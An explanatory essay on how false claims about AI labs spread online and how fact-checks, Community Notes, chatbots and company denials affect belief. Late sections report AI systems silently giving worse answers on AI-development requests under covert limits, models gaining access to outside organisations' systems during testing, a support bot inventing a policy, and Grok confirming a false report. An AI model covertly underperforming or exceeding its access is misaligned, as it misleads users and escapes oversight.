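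The shapes are also uncertain because Twitter's data linked every retweet to the original post, so researchers had to guess who had seen the claim from whom. Vosoughi and colleagues assumed that people retweet only what they see from accounts they follow. That assumption fits X poorly now, because about half of the "For you" feed comes from accounts the user does not follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the same cascades under other assumptions. For cascades of about 100 users or more, the new versions had little in common with the old ones. Of 135 comparisons of depth, breadth and related measures, 122 showed significant differences between methods.

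The number of people who retweeted a claim does not depend on this guesswork. So the finding is narrower than "falsehood spreads differently". Among the kind of rumours that fact-checkers examine, people on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 passed on false ones more readily than true ones. If a claim about a lab spreads through long chains, a company or platform can tell that it is popular, but not whether it is false.

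A rumour's age and users' imitation of one another may also affect sharing. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, analysed 126,301 Twitter cascades and found that sharing fell as a rumour aged, and fell faster for false rumours. Sharing also fell further down the chain, but less for false rumours. They interpret this smaller decline as herding, with users following earlier sharers when they might have caught the error. However, the herding result relies on cascade depth, which DeVerna and colleagues found hard to reconstruct.

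### Other feeds

Most of this research concerns Twitter before it became X. Work on other platforms mostly supports the idea that false or unreliable material attracts extra attention.

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, studied more than 10 million posts across seven platforms. They compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user, so that popular accounts could not distort the result. Links to lower-quality news sites drew more engagement than the same user's links to better ones, even on platforms where most users lean left. The study measured the quality of the site, not the truth of each story, so it would count a false report about OpenAI on a normally reliable site as higher-quality news.

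In Europe, Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) covered Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The researchers gathered about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on five subjects, including health and migration. Professional fact-checkers judged a sample of 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views. Misinformation made up about 25% of the weighted sample on TikTok and about 12% on YouTube. According to the Social Science Research Council, which published the key findings, low-credibility accounts on X received roughly ten times as much interaction as high-credibility ones, up from four times in the previous round. The ratio on YouTube was about eleven to one, and the researchers found no significant advantage for low-credibility accounts on LinkedIn.

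Researchers have found other exceptions. Mendoza, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023), in *A study on information disorders on social networks*, followed 1,000 fact-checked stories in Chile. False ones spread faster and reached more people on Twitter and Facebook, but the difference was much less clear on Instagram. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers in the Diffusion of Vaccine Misinformation* found almost no difference on a Taiwanese forum, where threads containing true information averaged 2.39 reposts and those containing misinformation averaged 2.33. How readily a claim spreads therefore depends partly on the site, its users and its ranking software, so a figure measured on X does not carry over to Reddit, where some of the Claude and ChatGPT claims circulated.

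Claims also spread between platforms. In *MPPFND* (2025), a dataset covering YouTube, X and Reddit, false claims appear on several platforms more often than true ones do. Counting reposts on one site misses this spread. The Gmail warning, for example, appeared on both X and a security firm's blog, and no single chain of reposts includes both posts.

### Why people pass on a warning

Vosoughi and colleagues looked for reasons why people retweet false claims more than true ones. They sampled about 5,000 users and some 25,000 tweets that these users could have seen in the 60 days before retweeting a rumour. They used software that sorts text by topic to measure how much each rumour differed from those tweets. False rumours were more novel than true ones. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. Vosoughi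 and colleagues do not claim that novelty causes retweets.

*Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* found more words of disgust, fear and surprise in false rumours than in true ones. False cascades also lasted longer, about 150 hours on average compared with 72 for true ones. Evidence on outrage is thinner. Of the emotions that consistently separate false rumours from true ones, disgust is the closest to outrage. These studies are also observational, so a striking event could have produced both the emotional words and the sharing.

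The idea that ambiguity helps rumours spread comes mainly from older research on word-of-mouth rumours. In Pröllochs and Feuerriegel's summary, a rumour has to seem important to win attention, and it thrives during the limited time before official channels confirm or deny it. They add that retelling a story in person takes some thought, which gives the teller a chance to doubt it, whereas reposting takes only a click.

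No study seems to have measured personal relevance, novelty, emotion or difficulty of checking for claims about lab policies, but the Gmail and ChatGPT rumours had a lot of all four. Both reached people who had used the product that day. In the ChatGPT rumour, the words "no longer" made an old restriction sound new. The Gmail rumour was about private email, so it easily caused fear and a sense of betrayal. Most readers would have found it hard to check the facts of either rumour.

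Two other things helped the Gmail warning spread. First, it told people to switch off a setting, and anyone who opened the menu found a setting, often already switched on. That looked like confirmation, although having a control for smart features is not evidence that emails are used for training. Second, people had little to lose by following the advice. A user who wrongly switched off smart features lost some convenience, while a user who wrongly ignored the warning might have given away years of correspondence. By that comparison, it was reasonable to follow the warning even if one thought it was probably false.

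The same reasoning applies to passing a warning on. People who are told to warn others can do so as a favour, and if the warning proves wrong, they have wasted a minute of a friend's time. This raises R directly, and it means people can share a claim without believing it. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that most people share news as they share gossip, for social reasons, and that an unusual story spreads because it is interesting, not because people have judged it true. That argument fits a screenshot of a dramatic ban notice better than a privacy warning, which people have some reason to care about getting right.

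### Carriers that look authoritative

In the Vosoughi study, the people who spread false claims had fewer followers and were less often verified than those who spread true ones. The typical false rumour on Twitter evidently did not need a prominent backer. The Gmail and ChatGPT claims did have prominent backers, including Malwarebytes and Kalshi.

A carrier like Malwarebytes or a law firm helps a claim spread in two ways. It has a large audience, so one post can reach more people directly than a long chain of private users. It also gives readers a reason to believe the claim. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (Kumar and Shah, 2018) describes an experiment in which workers saw 320 pairs of Wikipedia articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and had to pick out the hoax without looking anything up. They were right 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They tended to trust long hoaxes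 with many references and to suspect short genuine articles with few. Malwarebytes' step-by-step instructions and a law firm's client note have the same look of careful work as those long hoaxes.

Appeals to authority are common in false claims online. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compared false claims from social media with false claims from other outlets, holding topic, language and month constant. Emotional tactics, appeals to authority and suggestions that everyone already agrees were more typical of social media, while concealing or distorting information was more typical elsewhere. The study describes the tactics used in false claims, so it can't show that an authoritative tone makes people share them more.

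Several people or outlets repeating a claim can also look like independent sources. Jones and Malwarebytes both relied on the same Gmail menu, so a reader who trusted the claim because both had made it was counting one piece of evidence twice. Similarly, the number of outlets that repeated Nexta's claim about ChatGPT added no evidence for it. Platform data don't reveal these shared origins. Kalshi wrote its own post about a claim that was already circulating, so X's records would show a new cascade starting with Kalshi.

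Researchers who use such records to rank influential accounts can get the ranking badly wrong, even within a cascade. When DeVerna and colleagues reconstructed who had probably retweeted from whom, they attributed less influence to a few original posters and more to the many accounts that had passed their messages on. The new list of the most influential Twitter users overlapped with the old one by as little as 10%. Anyone looking for the account that made a rumour about a lab go viral may therefore blame the wrong one.

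### How many people a viral claim reaches

A small number of people spread most false news. Kumar and Shah concluded this in their survey of the early research, and later work on other sites agrees. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that only 0.08% of posts linked to low-credibility sites and only 0.13% of users had ever shared such a link. A small group of "superspreaders" accounted for most of the unreliable content. Exposure seems to be uneven too. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that conservative users mostly consumed news from lower-quality sites, and that this tendency was stronger among more extreme conservatives. Politically extreme users on either side were the most likely to comment, like or react angrily. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel cite an estimate that the average American adult saw and remembered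 1.14 false stories before the 2016 election.

These low figures are compatible with the 25% that fact-checkers found on TikTok, because the European sample contained only posts on contentious subjects and gave more weight to those with more views, while the Bluesky study counted every post on the site. Bluesky's figure also leaves out screenshots and false statements without a link, which is how the forged Claude notice spread.

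Because viewing can be concentrated among heavy users, a view count doesn't show how many people saw a claim. A million views could come from a million people who each saw the claim once, or from 50,000 heavy users who each saw it 20 times in different versions. The count also includes people who scrolled past, had already seen a denial, or reposted the claim to mock it.

But the research on concentration mostly tracks websites with a record of publishing falsehoods and the people who seek out those sites. The false reports about ChatGPT and Gmail came partly from ordinary technology and business outlets, whose readers weren't looking for misinformation. Exposure to these reports was probably spread more evenly than exposure to fake political news, so they may have reached more people, and those people may have been less committed to what they read.

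## What corrections do to belief

People who read in a technology news story that ChatGPT had stopped giving legal advice probably had no strong reason to want it to be true. They should be fairly easy to correct, and experiments suggest that such readers often are. But a correction usually removes only part of a false belief, and much of its effect can fade within weeks.

### How far a correction moves people

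The most informative experiments randomly assign people to see nothing, a false claim, or the claim followed by a correction. Everyone then rates how accurate the claim is.

In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments on about 17,600 Americans during the last two months of the 2020 election campaign. They tested the effects of false claims then circulating online and of PolitiFact's fact-checks of those claims. On a 100-point scale, the false claims raised belief by an average of 4.3 points and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5. People who saw both ended up about six points below people who saw neither, presumably because some people in every group had seen the claims before the survey.

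Political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), they report that the fact-checks reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, about a seventh of its range. The effect varied little by country. The false claims themselves had changed belief by less than 0.07 points.

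Corrections about COVID-19 vaccines had a smaller effect. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) surveyed 10,600 people and found that corrections improved accuracy by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, about a twentieth of its range. Corrections had the least effect on the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines. The false claims had no detectable effect on this group, perhaps because many already believed something similar.

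All these participants had to look at the correction. Porter and colleagues' survey did not let people skip past a video. On a real feed, most people never see the fact-check, and those who do may scroll past it. The corrections people meet by chance also tend to be weaker. According to a study cited in *Angry but Accurate* (2026), ordinary citizens wrote 96% of the tweets refuting COVID-19 misinformation. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested short comments of this kind on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. The comments lowered belief in false Facebook posts, and willingness to share them, by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale. Most of these effects were not statistically significant, and adding a link to a news organisation's fact-check made no significant difference. However, participants could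 not click the link, and few of the British participants believed the posts to begin with.

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, disagree widely about how well corrections work. A 2017 meta-analysis by Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracin and others estimated a very large effect, with *d* (the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations) between 1.14 and 1.33. In 2023, Chan and Albarracin pooled experiments on science and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims were, on average, not successful.

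That conclusion depends on an unusual measure. Suppose a false claim raises average belief from 2 to 3 on some scale, and a correction brings it down to 2.5. The correction has removed 0.5 of the false claim's influence and left 0.5. Chan and Albarracin counted the remaining influence as negative and pooled it with the amount removed, so this correction would score zero although it removed half the influence. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argued that the two quantities don't belong in one estimate and that combining them had produced the null result. Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied that they had measured whether corrections eliminate a false belief, a harder test than whether they reduce it. Pooling also let them use the experiments that didn't report both quantities, since only 28% did.

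The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. In the science data, corrections alone had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, a figure Chan and Albarracin accept. If belief follows a bell curve, the average corrected person believes the claim less strongly than about 65% of people who saw it uncorrected. The true effect may be smaller, because the data contained suspiciously few weak results, a sign that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail.

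False claims about labs may be somewhat easier to correct than false claims about science, because people often already have beliefs about the science, while few have a settled view of OpenAI's terms. But many people have firm opinions about technology companies, and they could resist a correction that requires them to think better of Google, much as vaccine sceptics resisted corrections.

### How long the effect lasts

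Experimenters test whether a correction's effect lasts by surveying the same people again without reminding them of the correction. In the vaccine experiments, 39% of the gain remained after two weeks, a result just short of statistical significance. Coppock and colleagues report that about 40% remained in three of the countries in Porter and Wood's earlier study. They also cite an experiment in the United States and Britain in which the gains did not last at all.

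*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers the original article's estimate of how much of a correction's effect survives, from 66% to 48.9% after a week and from 50% to 34.3% after more than two weeks. It also withdraws the finding that any effect was detectable after two weeks. The only statistical support for that finding came from a coding mistake, in which the analysis used answers from the wrong survey. Of six claims that the researchers followed for that long, only one still showed a clear effect. On the corrected figures, a fact-check that initially lowers belief by 10.5 points still lowers it by about 5 points a week later, and perhaps 3 or 4 the week after.

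The newest experiments also suggest that the effects of corrections fade quickly. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed 6,983 people and found that the effects largely disappeared within two weeks. *Lessons learned*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that they begin to weaken after about five to seven days. In one of the two experiments, people read fact-checks of two misleading campaign claims, about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and Kamala Harris's position on police funding. Among those who later received short reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate, the correction lasted for up to two weeks.

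The fading of a correction's effect matters more when the false claim keeps coming back. The Gmail warning appeared in print again nearly two months after Malwarebytes withdrew it. By then, a reader who had seen the retraction might remember little more than some trouble about Gmail and AI.

### Why a false claim outlives its correction

People can accept a correction and still reason from the false claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they usually study it with a story about a warehouse fire, as Nyhan and Reifler (2015) explain in *Displacing misinformation about events*. Participants read a series of short reports, one of which mentions badly stored flammable chemicals. Some later read that there were no such chemicals. These participants can answer that the warehouse held none when asked directly, but may still blame the chemicals when asked what caused the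 fire.

One explanation is that people build a story as they read. If the story blames chemicals for a fire, a correction that rules out the chemicals leaves the fire without a cause. People then fall back on the discredited cause because they prefer a wrong account to an incomplete one.

The other explanation is that a correction doesn't erase the claim from memory. People remember both, and a later question about the fire can remind them of the chemicals without reminding them that the chemicals were never there. Corrections that repeat the claim to deny it are at particular risk of this, since the claim may become familiar while people forget that it was false.

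The experiments give some support to each explanation. If people keep believing in a false cause because they have no other, giving them another should help. It did in a classic version of the study, where participants who learned of evidence of arson stopped blaming the chemicals. Two other findings fit the memory explanation better. The effect of a fact-check fades slowly, whereas a gap in the story would be there from the start, and reminders work even when they contain no new information. The two explanations could both be true.

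The effect could occur with the ChatGPT rumour. A reader might accept that OpenAI had not banned legal advice, then get a cautious answer about a tenancy dispute the following week and still attribute it to the ban.

### Denying a cause and replacing it

The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler tested whether replacing the cause works for political rumours too. In October 2012 the polling firm YouGov showed 1,000 Americans a series of news items about Don Swensen, a fictional state senator who suddenly resigns. A control group learned only of the resignation. Everyone else also read a hint that it was linked to a bribery investigation. Some of them then read Swensen's denial, which came with a letter from prosecutors confirming that he was not under investigation. A final group read the denial, the letter and a different explanation, that a university had chosen him as its president and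 he could not announce it until his predecessor stepped down.

| What people read after the resignation | Opinion of Swensen, compared with the control group (six-point scale) | Belief that he broke the law, compared with the control group (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Hint of bribery | −0.58 | +0.78 |
| Hint, denial and prosecutors' letter | −0.39 | +0.55 |
| Hint, denial, letter and another reason | +0.08 | +0.06 |

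The denial repaired about a third of the damage, despite being backed by better evidence than most denials. Adding another reason for Swensen's resignation repaired essentially all of it. The denial alone lowered the narrower belief that Swensen had resigned because of the investigation by 0.25 points on a four-point scale, and the denial with another reason lowered it by 0.58.

When Nyhan and Reifler weighted the experiment's answers to match the American population, the advantage of the alternative cause shrank, and it narrowly lost statistical significance in two of the three comparisons. Becoming a university president is also flattering, which might by itself have improved people's opinion of Swensen, though it is harder to see why it would make them think he was less likely to have taken bribes. On average, even people who received the full explanation thought it "somewhat likely" that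 a bribery investigation was behind the resignation. FORRT's *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2026 attempt to repeat the study with new data but does not give the result.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, reports on a meta-analysis in which fact-checks and alternative explanations modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Presentation seems to matter less. The consensus statement found corrections about equally effective whether their tone was rude, neutral or friendly. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction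 format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, found in four experiments that a correction's format had a limited effect.

A correction of a rumour about a lab should probably explain what prompted the rumour. In the Gmail case, "Google does not train Gemini on your email" leaves users wondering why their settings page looks different. A journalist who adds that Google reworded and moved existing controls gives them another explanation for the change. A full explanation was also available for Cursor's nonexistent login policy. A bug had logged people out, and an AI support agent had made up the policy as the reason. The forged Claude ban notice is harder to correct because a fact-checker who doesn't know who made the image or why can only say it is fake.

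### Whether corrections make things worse

For some years, many researchers and journalists believed that correcting people could entrench their false beliefs. The idea came largely from a 2010 paper by Nyhan and Reifler, who had students read a news story suggesting that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and gave some of them a correction as well. Among conservatives, those who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. This became known as the backfire effect. Wood recalls in IET's *Fact-checking shown to be highly effective in four-country study* that when he began working on misinformation, the consensus was that corrections made the problem worse.

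Larger tests did not find a backfire effect. According to Coppock and colleagues, Porter and Wood had tested corrections on 63 issues by 2019. Accuracy improved on more than 96% of them, and no correction backfired. Nyhan himself helped conduct a 2019 experiment in which a fact-check of a false claim by Donald Trump made Trump's supporters more accurate. Coppock's team found no backfire in its 24 tests. Porter and colleagues found none in ten countries, on a subject where earlier research had reported it.

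These results don't prove that nobody reacts this way. An average can hide a few people who move in the wrong direction, and a survey is calmer than an argument on X. But fact-checkers have little reason to leave a false claim uncorrected for fear of making believers more stubborn.

Corrections can still have unwanted effects on things other than belief. *Angry but Accurate* cites evidence that people corrected in public went on to share more partisan and more toxic material. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, raise the possibility that repeated fact-checks make a false belief seem more common than it is. Opponents may also quote a correction to attack it, spreading the original claim. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) treats this as a separate question from belief, to be tested on records of who reposted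 what. Its analysis of a Japanese vaccine rumour on X found decline rather than backfire.

A more practical risk is that a correction introduces people to a claim they would never otherwise have heard. This is a reason not to correct very small rumours, but it hardly applies to a claim that several news outlets have already published.

### Corrections that arrive late

Researchers can use Community Notes to study corrections outside the laboratory. These are user-written corrections that X attaches to posts once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Ugander and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X attached a note to only 6,757 of them (17%).

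To estimate what would have happened to a post without its note, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average matched the noted post's views, replies, likes and reposts in the hours before the note. They attributed any gap that opened afterwards to the note. As a check, they pretended that each note had arrived an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour.

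After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than its synthetic control, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were much smaller: 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. Notes cannot undo what happened before they arrived, and the two sets of figures together show how much that was. If a share *p* of a post's views came before the note, then:

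lifetime reduction = (1 − *p*) × reduction after the note

If *p* is the share of views that came before the note, then 5.5% = (1 − *p*) × 13.5%, so *p* is about 59%. The same calculation for reposts gives 75%. Posts continue to gain views after most of the reposting has happened.

Speed made a large difference. Half the notes in the study took more than about 23 hours to appear, and a quarter took more than 47.

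| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts over the post's life | Share of reposts that came before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 72% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 89% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 98% |

The final column shows the same calculation for each group. For the slowest notes, views after the note were 13.6% higher than expected and replies were 27% higher, so a late note may draw attention to a post that people had forgotten. Likes and reposts still fell, so the extra attention was probably not approval.

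Notes had their largest effect on long chains of reposts, which they shortened. Posts with notes spread through fewer successive sharers than similar posts that grew by the same amount. This may be because people far from the original author feel less loyalty to the author and are more willing to heed a note.

Notes were also followed by larger drops for posts with images than for text-only posts, and for posts that the note's writer had marked as containing altered media. Notes in simple language did better than those written for readers with more than ten years of schooling. These are associations, but they suggest that a note would work better on the forged Claude screenshot than on the ChatGPT rumour, where an accurate note has to explain the difference between a rule for customers and a rule for the chatbot. Since the study, X has begun to attach existing notes automatically to other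 posts that use the same image, which should help against a screenshot that many accounts upload separately.

Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that retweets and likes of misleading tweets fell after X made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. They suggested that notes came too late to affect the stage when posts spread fastest.

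The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If posts with and without notes were equally popular, a lifetime cut of 11.6% on the 17% of posts that got a note is only about 2% across all posts with a proposed note. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss so small a change. Chuai and colleagues also found no reduction when they compared tweets that displayed notes with tweets that didn't, which is harder to explain this way. But Slaughter and colleagues had readings every five minutes, so they could separate reposts made before the note from those made after it, while a tweet's total count mixes the two. Slaughter and colleagues also cite a separate study led by Chuai, which found that reposts fell by between 46% and 55% after a note during the same months of 2023.

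Slaughter and colleagues warn that a drop in reposts may not reflect a drop in belief, because users may only become less willing to endorse a noted post in public. However, an internal analysis by X reports that people who see a note are less likely to agree with the post. Because views fell much less than reposts, many people still see the claim after the note appears, though with the correction beneath it.

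### Asking a chatbot

People can also ask a chatbot about a rumour, and it can answer at once and address whatever they find unconvincing. These conversations seem to change minds. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports lower belief in the false claims but no lasting improvement in people's ability to tell true from false by themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about the Gmail rumour would therefore be no better prepared for the next rumour. People also don't seem to discount a correction because it comes from a machine. The consensus statement on health misinformation cites evidence that corrections worked equally well whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or another user.

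*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports experiments in which false information influenced people's reasoning about as much when it came from an AI system as from a person. Casting doubt on the AI source beforehand did not significantly reduce this influence, but debunking the specific claim afterwards did. Explicitly correcting a chatbot's mistake may therefore protect users more than a general warning that chatbots make mistakes.

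Chatbots can have trouble describing AI companies' policies accurately. The policies change often, so a model may have learned an outdated version. If it searches the web during a rumour, it will find the stories that spread the claim along with the fact-checks, some of which were also wrong about the policy. That may be why Grok confirmed the false reports about ChatGPT, though one incident isn't enough to tell how often chatbots make this mistake.

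A chatbot also has no special knowledge of what its maker does. Gemini cannot inspect the data Google used to train it, so its answer about Gmail is no better than the documents it has read, many of them Google's own. A chatbot can be more useful for questions about a policy's wording if it quotes the clause and gives its date and a link, so the user can check the text.

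## When the company corrects the record itself

Unlike a fact-checker or a chatbot, a lab usually knows whether a claim about its own policy is true, but it also has the strongest motive to deny the claim. Dropbox, the file-storage company, ran into this problem in December 2023, when it added AI features to summarise people's files and answer questions about them. The features sent data to OpenAI, and many customers concluded that OpenAI was training its models on their private documents. Dropbox strenuously denied this, but the criticism continued.

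In *The AI trust crisis*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) traced how Dropbox's own words had led people to believe it was training AI on their data. The company promised in its AI principles not to train AI models on customer data "without consent". Its settings page had a switch for third-party AI, which Willison found on in his account although he had never touched it. Someone who read both could think the switch gave that consent. Dropbox did promise in the switch's label that its partners never trained on the data and deleted it within 30 days. Willison thought Dropbox had built sensible features and explained them moderately well, but he called that a failing grade for a company holding so much private data.

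His wider complaint was that people no longer believed anything OpenAI said about its training data. He compared this to the theory that Facebook listens through phone microphones to choose its adverts. There are good arguments against that theory: phones don't let apps use the microphone invisibly, researchers can audit what a phone sends to Facebook, and too many employees would have to keep the secret. In his experience, none of them persuades anyone who has seen an advert for something they had just mentioned aloud. But he noticed that the comparison was imperfect, because nobody outside OpenAI could inspect its training data, so people who doubted the company had only its word to go on.

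### What a denial is worth

A company's denial is evidence against an accusation only if the company would be less likely to issue it when the accusation is true. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability that the company would make the statement if the accusation were false by the probability that it would make it if the accusation were true. At a ratio of 1, the statement is not evidence either way. Companies deny most accusations, so the ratio for a denial alone is close to 1.

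Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a rumour about a lab is true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that labs deny false rumours 95% of the time and true ones 80% of the time. A denial is then 95/80, or about 1.19, times as likely if the rumour is false. Dividing the odds by 1.19 gives 0.21, so the denial lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 17%.

Some denials deserve more weight than that. The table splits the same lab's possible replies into three kinds, with invented probabilities that add up to the figures above.

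| The lab's reply | Chance of this reply if the rumour is false | Chance if it is true | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the rumour is true, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific denial that others could disprove | 60% | 10% | 6 | 4% |
| Vague denial | 35% | 70% | 0.5 | 33% |
| No denial | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 50% |

On these figures, a vague denial makes the rumour *more* believable, because a lab with nothing to hide would probably have been more exact. But companies are also sometimes vague because lawyers prefer general language or because the press officer who answers doesn't know the facts, so the true ratio for vagueness is probably closer to 1 than the figure in the table. Google's reply about Gmail combined one exact sentence about Gemini with some vaguer ones.

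The ratio rises when outsiders could easily catch a lie, such as one about whether a chatbot still drafts contracts, or when the law could punish it.

In March 2026, Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon, which had alleged that the company could manipulate Claude during military operations. According to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated in court filings that the company could not remotely disable Claude or alter its behaviour once it was operating on the Pentagon's side. This statement deserves more weight than the same one posted on X, because courts can punish people who lie to them. But it covers only that deployment. Anthropic can change how Claude behaves on its own service, and did so in June 2026.

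An outside audit gives the public a source other than the company. How much that adds depends on what the auditors could see and whether they were free to publish a bad result. In the system card for its Fable 5 model, Anthropic reported that the results of external tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, matched its own assessment of how well the model could automate AI research. That is better evidence than Anthropic's opinion alone, but readers of the card are still relying on Anthropic's account of METR's tests.

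Embarrassing admissions are also more credible than denials, as was Anthropic's admission about its leaked source code. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained access to the assets of three outside organisations, and that the two Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. But an admission adds less credibility to any denial in the same statement, because a company can concede a small fault to make its denial of a large one sound honest.

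### Denials that persuade

The likelihood ratio measures how much a denial should change someone's mind. Experiments on corporate replies measure how much denials actually change minds, and persuasive replies are not always informative.

Jin, van der Meer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Corrective Communication and Employee Backup*, ran an online experiment with 817 American adults. Participants read about a campaign group, Love-Pets, that used Facebook to blame a fictitious manufacturer, NatureNutrition, for contaminated pet food. The company denied responsibility. According to the Institute for Public Relations, there were four versions of the reply. The company gave either a simple rebuttal or a longer factual explanation, and an employee either backed it up on social media or didn't.

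The longer explanation did less damage to the company's reputation than the simple rebuttal. Participants thought it was a better message, which improved their view of the company and made them less inclined to hold it responsible. The employee's support also reduced the blame on the company and made participants think worse of the accuser's message.

NatureNutrition does not exist, so the people persuaded by the detail had no way to check whether it was accurate. A company that had contaminated the food could also write a detailed explanation, and could probably find an employee to endorse it. An employee knows more than an outsider but depends on the company for a salary. Outside an experiment, however, detail has some value as evidence because other people can check it.

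A survey of 400 Lithuanian consumers found less difference between styles of reply. In *Storytelling for brand reputation protection*, Stravinskiene, Hopeniene and Skavicius showed people simulated fake news about Volkswagen, BMW or Audi, followed by replies in which the brand attacked the fake news, rebutted it or told a story of its own. All three replies were associated with higher trust in the brand. Storytelling scored highest for credibility and emotional appeal, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. People who identified strongly with a brand did not respond detectably differently. The fake news was mild, and people's views of German cars may be more settled than their views of AI labs, so the results are only a rough guide to what Anthropic or Google should write.

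Neither experiment covers what people think *other* people believe. emlyon's *Fake news* summarises three studies in which Mariconda, Pizzetti, Etter and Haack measured companies' reputations among 799 British participants before and after they saw false stories about the companies. Negative perceptions rose by 16% on average, regardless of the story's content or whether a fact-checking alert warned people it was false. Companies with good reputations lost the most.

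The researchers explain this by the third-person effect, the tendency to think that other people are easier to fool than oneself. Participants assumed that the false story had changed what others thought of the company, even when their own opinion had hardly changed. The researchers argue that people then move towards the opinion they attribute to everyone else, and may avoid the company. This is compatible with the finding that fact-checks usually lower belief in a false claim, because an alert that only marks a story as false is a minimal correction and doesn't tell readers whether anyone else has heeded it.

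*How to Counter Fake News* (Etter, Haack and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, therefore advises companies not to rely on factual corrections. It recommends monitoring how people react to a rumour, being open with customers before any crisis, and getting credible allies to speak up. This advice is about persuasion, and it would help a company whether the story was true or false. An ally's support is evidence that the story is false only if the ally would have criticised the company had it been true.

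### What Anthropic did in June

One set of accusations against Anthropic is unusual because the company had already admitted doing something very similar. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model at the time. The 319-page system card described new limits on requests for help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing the chips that run them. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on his blog the next day.

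Fable 5 also had safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which visibly handed the user over to an older model, but its limits on AI development were invisible. Anthropic said it could impose these limits by altering the user's prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its answers in a chosen direction), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small part of the model or a small add-on). Users would get a worse answer than Fable could have given, without being told. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

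Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude might speed up other developers who would build equally dangerous systems without similar safeguards, though it said it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Critics saw a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use AI safety as cover for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that it was appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion".

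Within about a day Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the limits visible. Its statement, which appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, also explained why it had hidden them. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model sooner and block fewer legitimate requests. The explanation is plausible, and a spokesperson warned that users might now see more false alarms. But secrecy also meant that researchers flagged by mistake could not find out and complain.

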